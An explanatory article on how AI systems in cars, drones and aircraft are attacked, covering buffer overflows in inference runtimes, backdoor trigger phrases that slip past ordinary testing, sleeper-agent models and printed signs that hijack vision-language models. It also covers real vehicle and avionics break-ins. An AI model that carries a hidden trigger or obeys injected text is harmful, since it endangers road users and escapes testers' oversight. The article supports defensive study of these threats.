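# Buffer overflows and hidden trigger phrases as attacks on AI systems in vehicles and aircraft

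## What an onboard AI system is and the two ways to subvert it

An onboard AI system is a trained model that runs on a computer inside a car, drone or aircraft, together with the software that feeds it data and passes on its output. Such models detect pedestrians in camera images, answer spoken questions and, in a growing number of cars, control the steering and braking. An attacker can subvert these systems in two ways. One is to exploit a programming mistake in the surrounding software. The best-known such mistake is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a reserved block of memory than it can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. The other is to give the model a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes it behave as the attacker chose when a trigger is present, and normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an object, an image pattern or a condition.

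Different specialists study the two kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity. In a vehicle, both kinds of attack target the same machine, so an attacker can choose the easier one.

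### The computers in a car and an aircraft

A conventional car has around 100 electronic control units, small computers that each look after one function, such as the brakes or the engine. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes how these units exchange messages over shared cables called CAN buses, which meet at a central gateway. The gateway passes messages between the car's main groups of computers, which *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) lists as powertrain, chassis, body, infotainment and communications. The infotainment system runs the screen, media, phone links and often the voice assistant. A telematics unit connects the car to the outside world over a mobile network.

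Newer designs have fewer and larger computers. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes a zone controller that manages all the devices in one part of the car, whatever their function, and connects to a powerful central computer through an Ethernet backbone. In Sghaier and colleagues' braking example, the zone controller collects the sensor readings, the central computer calculates the braking force, and the zone controller converts the result into signals for the brakes. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026) reports that layouts organised by function were still the most widely deployed in April 2026.

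The move to central computers creates a security risk. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) points out that one controller may now host both safety-critical and non-critical functions that used to run on separate units. Software partitions then have to provide the isolation that separate hardware once did.

Airliners have a similar layout with stricter divisions. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) uses the industry's own scheme, in which the aircraft control domain holds the flight controls and has the tightest security requirements, the airline information domain serves the crew and the operator, and the passenger domain carries entertainment and Wi-Fi. To save weight, manufacturers have moved many separate programs onto shared computing modules, known as integrated modular avionics. Gateways pass data between the domains, and some components serve more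 than one of them, so Habler and colleagues conclude that the separation "is not absolute". *Security and Performance Comparison of Different Secure Channel Protocols* (2016) notes that if the flight-control, crew and passenger networks all use the same wired technology, designers have to keep them apart physically or with firewalls and gateways. Drones are far simpler. A flight controller keeps the drone stable and turns commands into motor speeds, and a second computer often handles cameras and AI.

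### Which models can move the vehicle

The harm a subverted model can do depends first on where its output goes. Camera perception models detect lanes, signs, vehicles and people. They don't issue steering commands, but the planning software acts on their output, so a missed pedestrian can be as dangerous as a wrong steering command.

Most voice assistants are among the less dangerous onboard AI systems, because someone who subverted one could mislead the driver or change the destination but could not steer the car. General Motors began putting Google's Gemini in its cars in 2026 and plans its own assistant to work alongside it, according to Walford's *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (2026). Gemini also reached Google Maps on Apple's CarPlay in October 2026, where it answers questions and proposes routes, according to Dnistran's *Google Maps Is Getting Gemini AI In CarPlay*. In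 July 2026, Tesla's assistant, Grok, could add stops to a route and set reminders, while voice control of the driving system was still in development, according to *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to describe the scene and choose a manoeuvre. A vision-language-action model produces the motion itself. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began a full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action model on 22 September 2026, with a compressed version for cars with weaker chips, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). XPENG's chairman classes the compressed version as Level 2, meaning the driver must keep watching the road. Earlier designs used a language model to translate between seeing and acting,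 whereas the second-generation model handles images, language and motion together, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. Test cars have run in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July, and XPENG plans its first international deliveries for the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026).

In-car assistants are starting to gain some control over driving. According to *何小鹏：G9L将搭载“VLA+VLM舱驾一体”功能* (2026), in the business daily 每日经济新闻, XPENG's chairman announced a merged cabin-and-driving function that can interpret vague speech and give driving commands directly to the car. Leikeji reports that users can tell the car to stop or park. When speech can control the car, a hidden trigger phrase can affect road safety.

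In aviation, learned models that steer are found mainly on drones. A model may choose a landing spot or an object to follow, and the flight controller carries out the choice. The airliner control systems that Habler and colleagues list are conventional avionics, such as navigation receivers, transponders and collision-avoidance units.

### Weights and runtime

A model on a vehicle's computer has two parts, and an attacker can attack either. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input. The inference runtime is the software that runs the trained network on the onboard computer. It loads the weights into memory, takes in a camera frame, computes the network's output and passes it to the next program.

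A toy model with only two weights multiplies the size of an obstacle by 0.9 and the closing speed by 0.4, then adds the results. The software around it brakes the car if the sum is above 1. For an obstacle of size 1.0 and a closing speed of 0.5, the sum is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the car brakes. If an attacker changes the first weight from 0.9 to 0.1, the sum falls to 0.3 and the car drives on. If the attacker instead raises the braking threshold from 1 to 2, the car also drives on, but an inspector who compares the weights with the originals finds no difference. Sghaier and colleagues warn that a compromised runtime can change an AI system's behaviour while the model itself stays intact, as in this second attack.

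### A buffer overflow in twenty bytes

Suppose a car's program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a traffic notice, one byte per character, and keeps the current speed limit in the next 4 bytes. The notice "WELCOME TO RING ROAD" arrives, which is 20 characters long including spaces. The program copies it into memory one character at a time without checking that it fits.

| Stretch of memory | Before the notice | After the notice |
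|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–16: text field | empty | "WELCOME TO RING " |
| Bytes 17–20: speed limit | 120 | "ROAD", which the program reads as 1,145,130,834 |

Memory doesn't record that the last four bytes are letters, so when the program next looks up the speed limit, it reads them as a number. In the byte order that most processors use, that number is a little over a billion. An accidental overflow usually produces a nonsense value like this and often crashes the program. An attacker would choose the last four bytes to form a believable speed limit.

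A length check before the copy would have prevented this. Some programming languages make such checks automatically and so provide memory safety, meaning that a program can read and write only the memory meant for it. C and C++, which are common in embedded software, leave the checks to the programmer.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI distinguish two kinds of buffer overflow in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*. One occurs on the stack, where a running function keeps its temporary values, and the other on the heap, a pool of memory for other data. Either can corrupt data, expose secrets, cause crashes or allow unauthorised code execution. The speed limit is an example of corrupted data. Code execution is worse because an attacker who controls the neighbouring bytes may be able to take over the program if those bytes help determine which instruction runs next. The agencies call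 these flaws "unforgivable defects", partly because effective remedies have long existed.

### A backdoor, and why ordinary tests pass

A backdoor requires no programming mistake. Someone could add examples to the training data of a driving model that accepts spoken requests, always pairing the phrase "violet umbrella" with the answer "keep speed", whatever the road looks like. Training adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces its examples, including these. The finished model has in effect learned to keep speed if the request contains "violet umbrella" and to drive properly otherwise. This rule exists only as a pattern across the weights, so a programmer who reviews the code will not find it. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent when it has a backdoor that stays dormant through testing and acts when its trigger appears.

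Ordinary tests miss the rule because they almost never contain the phrase. Suppose that spoken requests draw on 10,000 equally common words. Any two neighbouring words then have a 1 in 100 million chance of being "violet umbrella". A million test requests of ten words each contain 9 million neighbouring pairs, so there is about a 9% chance that the phrase appears at all. If it does, the testers will probably see only one wrong answer in a million. Real speech is less uniform, which favours the attacker, who can pick a pair of words that nobody says. Vassilev and colleagues include rarity in normal operation in their definition of a trigger, because a common trigger would hurt the model's performance and make its users suspicious.

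Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate and its false activation rate. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If it does so on 190 of 200 such inputs, the rate is 95%. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor activates. If it activates on 3 of 10,000 such inputs, the rate is 0.03%.

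A car's camera model that processes 30 frames a second handles 108,000 frames in an hour, so a 0.03% rate would mean about 32 unexplained outputs. A rate that users would not notice in a chatbot could therefore be noticeable on the first test drive. The attack success rate per frame can also differ greatly from the rate per encounter, since a car may photograph a roadside object dozens of times as it passes.

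### Prompt injection needs no tampering

An attacker can also misdirect a model without changing its weights or software. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads as part of its normal work. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to applications joining untrusted input to trusted instructions. They call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text in an outside resource, such as a web page, instead of typing it in. If a vehicle has a camera, the attacker can put the text on a printed sign.

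UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes how Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues tried this on vision-language models. Their signs succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against driverless cars and 68.1% against drone landing. The drone tests used simulators, and the driving tests used photographs of real roads. Printed signs also overrode the navigation of a small robot car in a university corridor. The models, GPT-4o and InternVL, are general-purpose, so these rates are weak evidence of how any carmaker's own driving model would perform.

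Prompt injection and backdoors can look alike to a driver, since both can make the car misbehave when certain words appear. Prompt injection is easier for a tester to find by trying out instructions, because anyone can exploit the weakness. To trigger a backdoor on purpose, the tester would have to guess an arbitrary phrase that perhaps only one person knows.

### Where an attacker can stand

The routes open to an attacker depend on the attacker's position.

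- A data supplier provides training examples, or contaminates a public collection that developers later use, and never needs to touch a vehicle. Vassilev, in a separate NIST presentation, puts the share of poisoned data that can induce failures at about 0.001%, which would be 1,000 examples in a set of 100 million.
- A model supplier delivers finished weights, which a carmaker may then adapt. Sghaier and colleagues single out third-party datasets and pre-trained models as ways for a backdoor to enter a car.
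- An insider at the manufacturer or one of its contractors may be able to alter the training code, the weights or the inference runtime before release.
- A remote intruder comes in over a wireless or internet connection and usually needs a software flaw such as a buffer overflow. Researchers have broken into production cars in this way.
- A person with physical access may be a mechanic, a passenger or a thief. In aviation, Habler and colleagues also count access to crew devices, and they note that an attacker on board has great destructive potential but can bring and hide few tools.

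To use a backdoor, someone usually has to plant the rule and someone has to present the trigger. These can be different people acting years apart. For example, a supplier's employee could plant the rule during training, and a stranger could later present the trigger on a roadside sign. If the trigger is a condition such as a date or a place, nobody has to present it. An intruder may also be able to plant the rule after training, by exploiting a memory error to change the running model's weights in the computer's memory.

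## How attackers get into the computers of cars and aircraft

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model before delivery has to get into the vehicle's computers afterwards. Attackers have usually entered cars through the infotainment system, but a growing share of reported flaws is in the online services behind it. Airliners give outsiders far fewer ways in, and most published attacks on their internal networks require someone to attach a device to the aircraft.

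### From the dashboard to the brakes

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They cut the engine's power to the wheels while the Jeep was on the highway and disabled its brakes in a car park, but they could steer it only when it was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US to install a fix, according to Öz's *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (2026).

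The Jeep attack relied on two missing security checks rather than a buffer overflow. The infotainment system ran a service that accepted commands over the mobile network without a password. A second chip in the same unit exchanged messages with the car's CAN buses, and it accepted new software without checking who had written it. Miller and Valasek installed their own software on this chip, which let them send the same kinds of messages as the car's own computers.

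Many head units, the dashboard computers that run the infotainment system, still divide the work between two chips. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in the Mazda In-Vehicle Infotainment (IVI) System* (2024) examines a Mazda unit whose main chip runs Linux and the apps the driver sees, while a simpler microcontroller appears to handle the CAN connection. This division protects the car only if the second chip blocks dangerous requests, and it can't block every request because drivers use the touchscreen to change how the car behaves. *Harness*, a USENIX paper on the Android Automotive operating system, likewise notes that infotainment systems often support vehicle controls, so an attacker who takes one over may gain its permissions.

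In *Head Unit at Risk*, a paper published in November 2026 for the security conference CCS, Yanbo Xu, Yan Meng, Guoxing Chen and Haojin Zhu studied two BYD models, the Qin Plus and Song Plus, and the Lynk & Co 06 Remix. They manipulated driver assistance by hacking only the infotainment operating system, according to Laskov's *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (2026). They also intercepted traffic between car and cloud, which let them monitor the car's telemetry remotely.

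Miller and Valasek had to take over the Jeep's second chip before they could affect the brakes, whereas Xu and colleagues needed only the infotainment operating system to affect driver assistance. Driver assistance often relies on models that process camera images, but an attacker can also change its behavior by sending it a false setting or request. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that they influenced driver assistance, not that they changed a model's weights.

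Other attacks have reached only the infotainment system. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) reports two successful attack chains of this kind. One started with an app from the vehicle's own app store that contained hidden remote-access code, and the other used a known flaw to run the attacker's program remotely. The paper describes the next step, through a vulnerable gateway to the braking or steering controllers, as "a likely consequence", but does not report testing it.

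In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), testers with physical access to a real car took control of its gateway by exploiting a buffer overflow in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. From the gateway, they altered the software of the body control module, the unit that typically runs the locks and lights. In another car, they found secret keys stored in the telematics unit. With those keys, they could pose as the manufacturer's cloud service and insert their own code into a software update.

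### Memory errors in Bluetooth and radio software

Four years before the Jeep attack, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues used buffer overflows to take control of a production car over Bluetooth and, separately, over the mobile network, as they describe in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011). The programs that handled these connections lacked a proper length check, as in the traffic-notice example. Either route let the researchers send messages to the car's other computers. The same group had used such messages a year earlier to disable the brakes of a moving car on a disused runway.

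A more recent Bluetooth attack reached only the infotainment system. In July 2025 the firm PCA Cyber Security published PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in Bluetooth software that several carmakers use. The most serious was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to put chosen data there. The researchers ran their own code on infotainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. Such code can track the car's location, record sound in the cabin and copy the phone book. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, and many units asked the user to approve the pairing. Volkswagen said the flaws gave no access to steering, brakes or driver assistance.

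An attack through a car's mobile modem needs no pairing. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a buffer overflow in the way one modem handled 3G data. TechNadu's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Connected Car Modems Expose Critical Vehicle Security Risks* describes how an attacker could run code on the modem and then control the head unit, displaying arbitrary content or manipulating system functions. The intrusion spread beyond the modem even though the driver's apps ran on a separate processor. The demonstration did not extend to the brakes or steering.

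Few recorded memory errors come with demonstrations like these. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) cites a flaw in car audio software that corrupts memory while the program copies data from one buffer to another. The public record of that flaw describes no break-in. The paper also cites a flaw that let a specially made MP3 file temporarily disable the media player of a 2021 Chevrolet Equinox. A reader told only that a car has "a vulnerability" cannot tell whether it resembles the Equinox case or the Jeep case.

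### The shift towards apps and cloud services

The best recent evidence on how common each kind of flaw is comes from a study of 413 reported flaws in automotive software by Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology. They took records for January 2022 through September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, cross-checked them against other sources, and sorted the flaws by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each one arose.

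Öz reports that external applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%. About 45% were rated high severity, according to Nordqvist's *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (2026). The largest group of flaws arose during coding, and the next largest during design.

The team compared these figures with research covering 2010 to 2019. In gHale's *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (2026), Basu says the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. A change of method alone can produce such a rise, so the researchers also applied the earlier study's method to the new records and found that the share for external software still went up.

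Many of these weaknesses are simple. Basu mentions passwords that nobody had changed since installation. In December 2024 the industry learned that data from around 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been open to anyone online for months. The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses. The fault was in a cloud service that collected data from the cars, so nobody had to break into a car to read it. Ethical hackers found the fault after a whistleblower tipped them off.

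The study counted 413 flaws, but only 17 automotive flaws from the same period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects with five tools and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into larger systems. Nordqvist points out that a vulnerable library in a project does not prove that any particular car contains it in an exploitable form.

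*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found a similar division, with 49.5% of the flaws outside the vehicle and 45.8% inside it. Cloud platforms had 245 flaws, about three quarters of those outside the vehicle. Infotainment had 70% of the flaws inside the vehicle, while a group that includes driver assistance and the gateway had 15.5%. Each car connected to an average of 5.1 cloud platforms. Because these platforms handle remote control, an intruder who takes one over may be able to command a car without exploiting any program inside it.

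Basu and Staron's earlier study allows an estimate of how many flaws were memory errors. It covers 1,663 flaws reported from 2018 through September 2024 and counts the most common types for each year. The table adds up five of those types: buffer copies without a length check, writes outside the permitted memory, reads outside it, use-after-free errors and a general category for buffer mistakes. The yearly totals are the sums of the study's counts for each component.

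| Year | Reported flaws | Memory errors | Share | In chips and embedded software | In external applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 175 | 62 | 35% | 134 | 9 |
| 2019 | 363 | 200 | 55% | 334 | 3 |
| 2020 | 295 | 115 | 39% | 226 | 11 |
| 2021 | 297 | 96 | 32% | 209 | 41 |
| 2022 | 239 | 57 | 24% | 95 | 77 |
| 2023 | 174 | 28 | 16% | 22 | 53 |
| 2024, to September | 117 | 6 | 5% | 1 | 38 |

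Memory errors made up 473 of 1,130 flaws (about 42%) from 2018 through 2021, and 91 of 530 (about 17%) from 2022 through September 2024, the period covered by the 413-flaw study. Both shares are probably underestimates, because the tally leaves out rarer kinds of memory error. Reports of SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites and apps, rose from 10 to 77 between the two periods.

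The fall in memory errors does not show that chip software has become safe. The 2019 peak came largely from reports about Qualcomm's chips. Reports for chips and embedded software then fell from 334 in 2019 to one in the first nine months of 2024, and changes in reporting probably explain part of such a steep drop. The Gothenburg researchers' later study found that chipmakers differ in how openly they disclose flaws.

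Chip flaws also matter more for AI than one would expect from their falling numbers. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 180 flaws in the software of automotive systems-on-chip. These chips can combine ordinary processors, communication interfaces and the accelerators that run neural networks. Several carmakers often buy the same chip, so one flaw can affect cars of different brands.

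### Malware that arrived as an update

Criminals have also got into head units, not just researchers giving demonstrations. In June 2026 Kaspersky discovered malware that an automatic update service had delivered to Android head units. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* calls it the first documented case of its kind.

CyberInsider reports that Kaspersky researcher Dmitry Kalinin first noticed an app that had no interface and did not imitate any legitimate program. Malware that tricks people into installing it usually has a disguise, so the owners were probably not installing this app themselves. Kaspersky traced it to a legitimate system program on head units that run DoFun software. That program collects usage data and installs updates on command from a server. Some carmakers install the head units at the factory, and owners also buy them as upgrades.

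The malware downloaded further components in stages. It was designed to commit advertising fraud and run a proxy botnet, a network of infected devices through which criminals route their internet traffic. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) notes that it did not aim to control the vehicle directly. CyberInsider says the affected units have only limited vehicle functions, but TechRadar's *Even connected car head units are being targeted by hackers now* says that some head units combine multimedia with vehicle control.

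The attackers did not need to exploit a memory error, because the head unit installed what its update service sent. A service that can install any program could also replace a model's weights if the same computer stores them, though Kaspersky found no replaced weights in this case. Signed updates make this kind of attack harder, unless the attacker can get a malicious update signed.

### Why airliners keep the cabin apart

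An airliner's cabin network serves hundreds of passengers using their own phones and laptops. Its entertainment software changes often, and a crash in that software is only a nuisance, but a fault in the flight controls could be fatal. Separate networks keep a fault or intrusion in the cabin from spreading to the avionics, and they let an airline change its entertainment system without proving the flight controls safe again.

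Some information still has to cross between the networks, such as the aircraft's position for the moving map on a seat-back screen. A designer can let such data flow out to the cabin and block anything coming back, but safety then depends on the device that enforces this rule. The Boeing 787 linked its networks more closely than earlier airliners did. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore set special conditions requiring Boeing to protect the control systems against access from the passenger side.

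### The dispute over the 787's code

In 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found code for the 787's networks on a Boeing server that anyone could reach over the internet. After analysing it, he reported buffer overflows and other memory errors in a crew information and maintenance system that Honeywell supplies. He presented these findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2019. The system is between the cabin and the avionics, in the part of the network that serves the airline and crew.

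Santamarta argued that an attacker could use these errors as one stage of a longer attack. The attacker would enter through a less protected network, such as in-flight entertainment, take over the maintenance system, and then try to send commands to the avionics. Santamarta read the code but did not test the attack on a rig, and he had no 787 to try it on. He acknowledged that he could not say how far an attacker would get.

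Boeing rejected the conclusion. The company said it had tested the scenarios with Honeywell, in a laboratory and on a 787, and that the aircraft's other defences stopped them. It argued that IOActive had studied one part of the network with basic tools and without access to the whole system, and had not described how a remote attacker could reach the avionics. The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment of the issue.

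Santamarta had evidence that the code contained memory errors, while Boeing had evidence that attackers could not use them to reach important systems. Boeing did not publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat its tests, so the public evidence that the errors existed is much stronger than the evidence for either side's account of their consequences. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who co-wrote the 2011 car study, warned at the time that dismissing a flaw because other protections surround it has a poor record in computer security.

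### A device on the 737's data bus

Seven years later, Savage and colleagues from UC San Diego and Oberlin College presented an attack on the Boeing 737 Next Generation and 737 MAX at the USENIX Security Symposium. These models make up more than 95% of the active 737 fleet, according to *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack* (Ryan, 2026). The attack requires someone to first attach a small device to the aircraft's electronics on the ground, which the researchers estimate would take about a minute.

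The device interferes with a data bus that connects avionics units. These include the flight management computer, which holds the flight plan and calculates takeoff figures, and the display unit that pilots use to enter and check that information. The researchers altered the flight plan and the values used for weight, balance and takeoff, and hid some signs of the change on the pilots' display. A wrong weight can lead to a wrong takeoff speed, which is more dangerous when the display hides the error from the crew.

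The team tested the attack on a laboratory rig made from real 737 components and software, and later repeated it in a Boeing laboratory, but never tried it on an operating aircraft. The attack overrides legitimate messages, so it does not require a buffer overflow or control of the computer that sends them. The flight management computer runs a conventional program without a trained model.

The researchers regard the danger as real but not immediate. Aaron Schulman, a senior author, says in Electronics Online's *Hardware implant exposes new risk in aircraft electronics* that they want the industry to deal with such risks "well before they become dangerous". He adds that all the authors routinely fly on 737s and expect to keep doing so. Savage sounded more urgent when he told WIRED, "I would not sleep on this one." The researchers note that an attacker would need planning and technical knowledge,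 that pilots could take manual control, and that other cockpit displays would still show some correct information.

Boeing, which first heard from the team in 2020, says that existing protections in the aircraft and its surroundings significantly limit the feasibility and risk of a real attack. The researchers nevertheless suggest removing or blocking the unused maintenance connector that the device relies on, and adding software that detects the attack. In the longer term, they want avionics units to authenticate the messages they receive.

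Earlier work had found the same weakness in other aircraft. In 2019, CISA warned in *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics* that someone with unsupervised physical access to an aircraft could attach a device to its CAN bus and inject false data. The instruments could then show a wrong altitude, airspeed or angle of attack. Daniel Dorigatti, Martin Strohmeier and Stephan Neuhaus carried out similar attacks on the data protocols of Boeing aircraft in *Air-Bus Hijacking*. These attacks also required physical access to the bus, and Laskov notes that there is currently no way to carry them out from outside the aircraft.

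An attacker can send false messages to an aircraft by radio, without physical access to it. *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs* (Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the text messages that air traffic controllers and pilots exchange. A false message can mislead a crew without the attacker controlling any computer on board.

### Memory errors in drone autopilots

Drones lack the layers of separation that protect an airliner's flight controls. PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot that runs on a drone's flight controller. In 2023 its developers disclosed two buffer overflows. One came from a faulty size check in the code that reads messages from the pilot's radio control. The other was in code that reads data from a sensor, and a malfunctioning sensor could set it off without an attacker.

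The advisories warned that either flaw could make a drone behave unexpectedly. They did not report an attack on a flying drone, and the developers fixed both flaws. An attacker who exploited the radio flaw would reach the computer that controls the motors directly, without having to get through a gateway.

The flight controller usually runs conventional control software and can ignore or replace commands from the drone's second computer, which runs the camera models. An overflow in PX4 could therefore crash a drone whose AI model was working correctly, but it would not by itself give access to the model's weights.

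### Break-ins that reached a computer running a model

The clearest case is a remote attack on real Tesla cars that Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, described in 2018. The attack began in the web browser on the centre screen and ended with full control of the Autopilot computer, which ran the neural networks that interpreted the camera images. The lab reported in 2019 that it had used this control to steer a Model S with a game controller. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018.

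Keen Security Lab took over the steering by sending its own commands, without needing to change the networks' weights. But the attack also gave it access to the computer that runs the model, where altering the weights or the inference runtime becomes practical. None of the other car break-ins described here was shown to get that far into a driving system. Xu and colleagues used the infotainment system to change how driver assistance behaved, and an intruder in the gateway can send false messages to other units, but neither attack requires control of the computer that runs the camera models.

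An attacker who breaks into a car's infotainment system reaches a different kind of AI, the voice assistant. The attacker may be able to read the driver's questions or change the assistant's answers. If the assistant's model runs in the cloud, its weights are not stored in the car, so the attacker cannot alter them there. If carmakers merge the cabin and driving functions, as XPENG plans to, the same break-in could also expose a model that affects driving.

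The published attacks on airliners (the 737 device, the bus attacks and the disputed 787 scenario) all concern conventional avionics and did not reach a computer that runs a trained model. To reach a model on a drone, an attacker would have to compromise the second computer or the link to it, and the PX4 flaws did not give access to either.

An intruder who reaches a driving computer may find further memory errors close to the model. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scanned the source code of open-source driving projects and found that complex modules with perception functions tended to contain more flaws. Integer overflows and poor checks on incoming data were especially common. An integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space, and it can lead to a buffer overflow if the program uses the faulty number as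 a length. Such flaws tended to persist from one version of a project to the next.

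## How a memory error can change what a model does

A memory error in the software around a model can alter the model's weights, stop the model from finishing its computation, or give an attacker control of the program that runs it. The clearest experiments used servers and desktop computers, and in some of them the researchers first added an exploitable flaw to the software.

### From a false size to a wrong answer

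The attack begins with data that the inference runtime has to read. This can be an input, such as an image or a sound recording, or the model file, which holds the weights and a list of the computations to perform. Both contain numbers that describe their own size, such as the height and width of an image or the dimensions of each block of weights in a model file. The runtime uses these numbers to reserve memory and decide how many values to write. If it doesn't check them properly, a false size can make it write past the end of the reserved memory, just as the overlong traffic notice overwrote the speed limit.

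The consequences of an overflow depend on what is stored next to the buffer. If the overflow changes the model's weights, the model keeps running with the new values. The runtime reports no error because almost any number is a valid weight, so people notice only if the model's answers become visibly worse.

The overflow may instead damage the runtime's records, such as the list of steps still to perform. The program may then crash, repeat a step forever or skip part of the computation. A crash is the easiest to notice because the answers stop arriving, and a carmaker can program the car to alert the driver when that happens. Skipped computation is harder to spot. If the planning software doesn't check how old an answer is, it may keep acting on the result for an earlier camera frame.

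The worst case is code execution, because an attacker who controls the program can replace the model's answers without changing its weights. The attacker can also suppress error messages, which makes code execution the hardest result to notice from outside.

### A classifier with two weights

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum, like the toy braking model described earlier. *Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019) explains that a neuron also adds a constant and passes the result through another function. A toy classifier can omit both steps.

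Suppose the classifier has the weights 2 and −1, and the car stops if the score is positive and goes otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, so the car stops. If an overflow replaces the first weight with 0, the score for the same input becomes 0 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the car goes.

A smaller change to the same weight has a narrower effect:

| Input | Original weights (2, −1) | First weight changed to 0 | First weight changed to 0.9 |
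|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, stop | −1, go | −0.1, go |
| (2, 1) | 3, stop | −1, go | 0.8, stop |
| (1, 3) | −1, go | −3, go | −2.1, go |

If the first weight is 0, the classifier outputs "go" for all three inputs, and a short test would reveal the error. A value of 0.9 changes only one output. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs to make a small change in the right place, which takes much more knowledge than causing general damage.

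The car could also go when it should stop even if the weights are unchanged. If the runtime skips the computation, a "go" from the previous frame may still be in memory. An attacker who controls the program can let the classifier calculate "stop" and then overwrite that answer with "go".

### ExecuTorch and the flaws of 2025

ExecuTorch is an example of an onboard inference runtime whose code is public and has been examined by outside experts. It runs models built with PyTorch, a deep-learning library, on small devices. PyTorch's *Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0* lists microcontrollers, phones and laptops. Mergen Nachin of Meta says it became generally available in October 2025 and has 14 hardware backends, which adapt it to different makers' chips. Developers can also use it to put AI apps on Qualcomm-powered devices, including cars, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Bringing Edge AI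 Performance to PyTorch Developers with ExecuTorch 1.0*. Carmakers could therefore use it, but this doesn't show that any particular car does.

In August 2025, Meta disclosed several memory errors in the code that loads models. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949 Detail* (2025) describes a heap buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-333* (2026), it affected every release up to 0.6.0, and version 0.7.0 fixed it. A group of related overflows could crash the runtime and might also allow code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) gives them a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. GCVE (2025) records that, five days after publication, CISA knew of no attacks that used these overflows.

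Two other ExecuTorch flaws began with an integer overflow. The flaw in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026) could make the runtime reserve too little memory. The one in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) could make it reserve overlapping blocks of memory. If one block held weights and the other held temporary results, running the model would overwrite its weights.

The descriptions of these two flaws are similar, and both mention possible code execution, but the flaw with overlapping blocks has a severity score of 9.8 and the other only 5.9. The scores come from different versions of the scoring system and are also based on different assumptions about access. The 9.8 is for an attack over a network that needs no action by the user, while the 5.9 is for one that needs local access and some user action. In a car, the danger would similarly depend on how model files reach the runtime.

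### The 2026 security review

The most detailed evidence about ExecuTorch comes from a review that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. Three consultants examined the code from 12 January to 11 February 2026. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) lists 42 findings: 8 rated high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one unrated. In 32 of the 42, the software did too little to validate its data.

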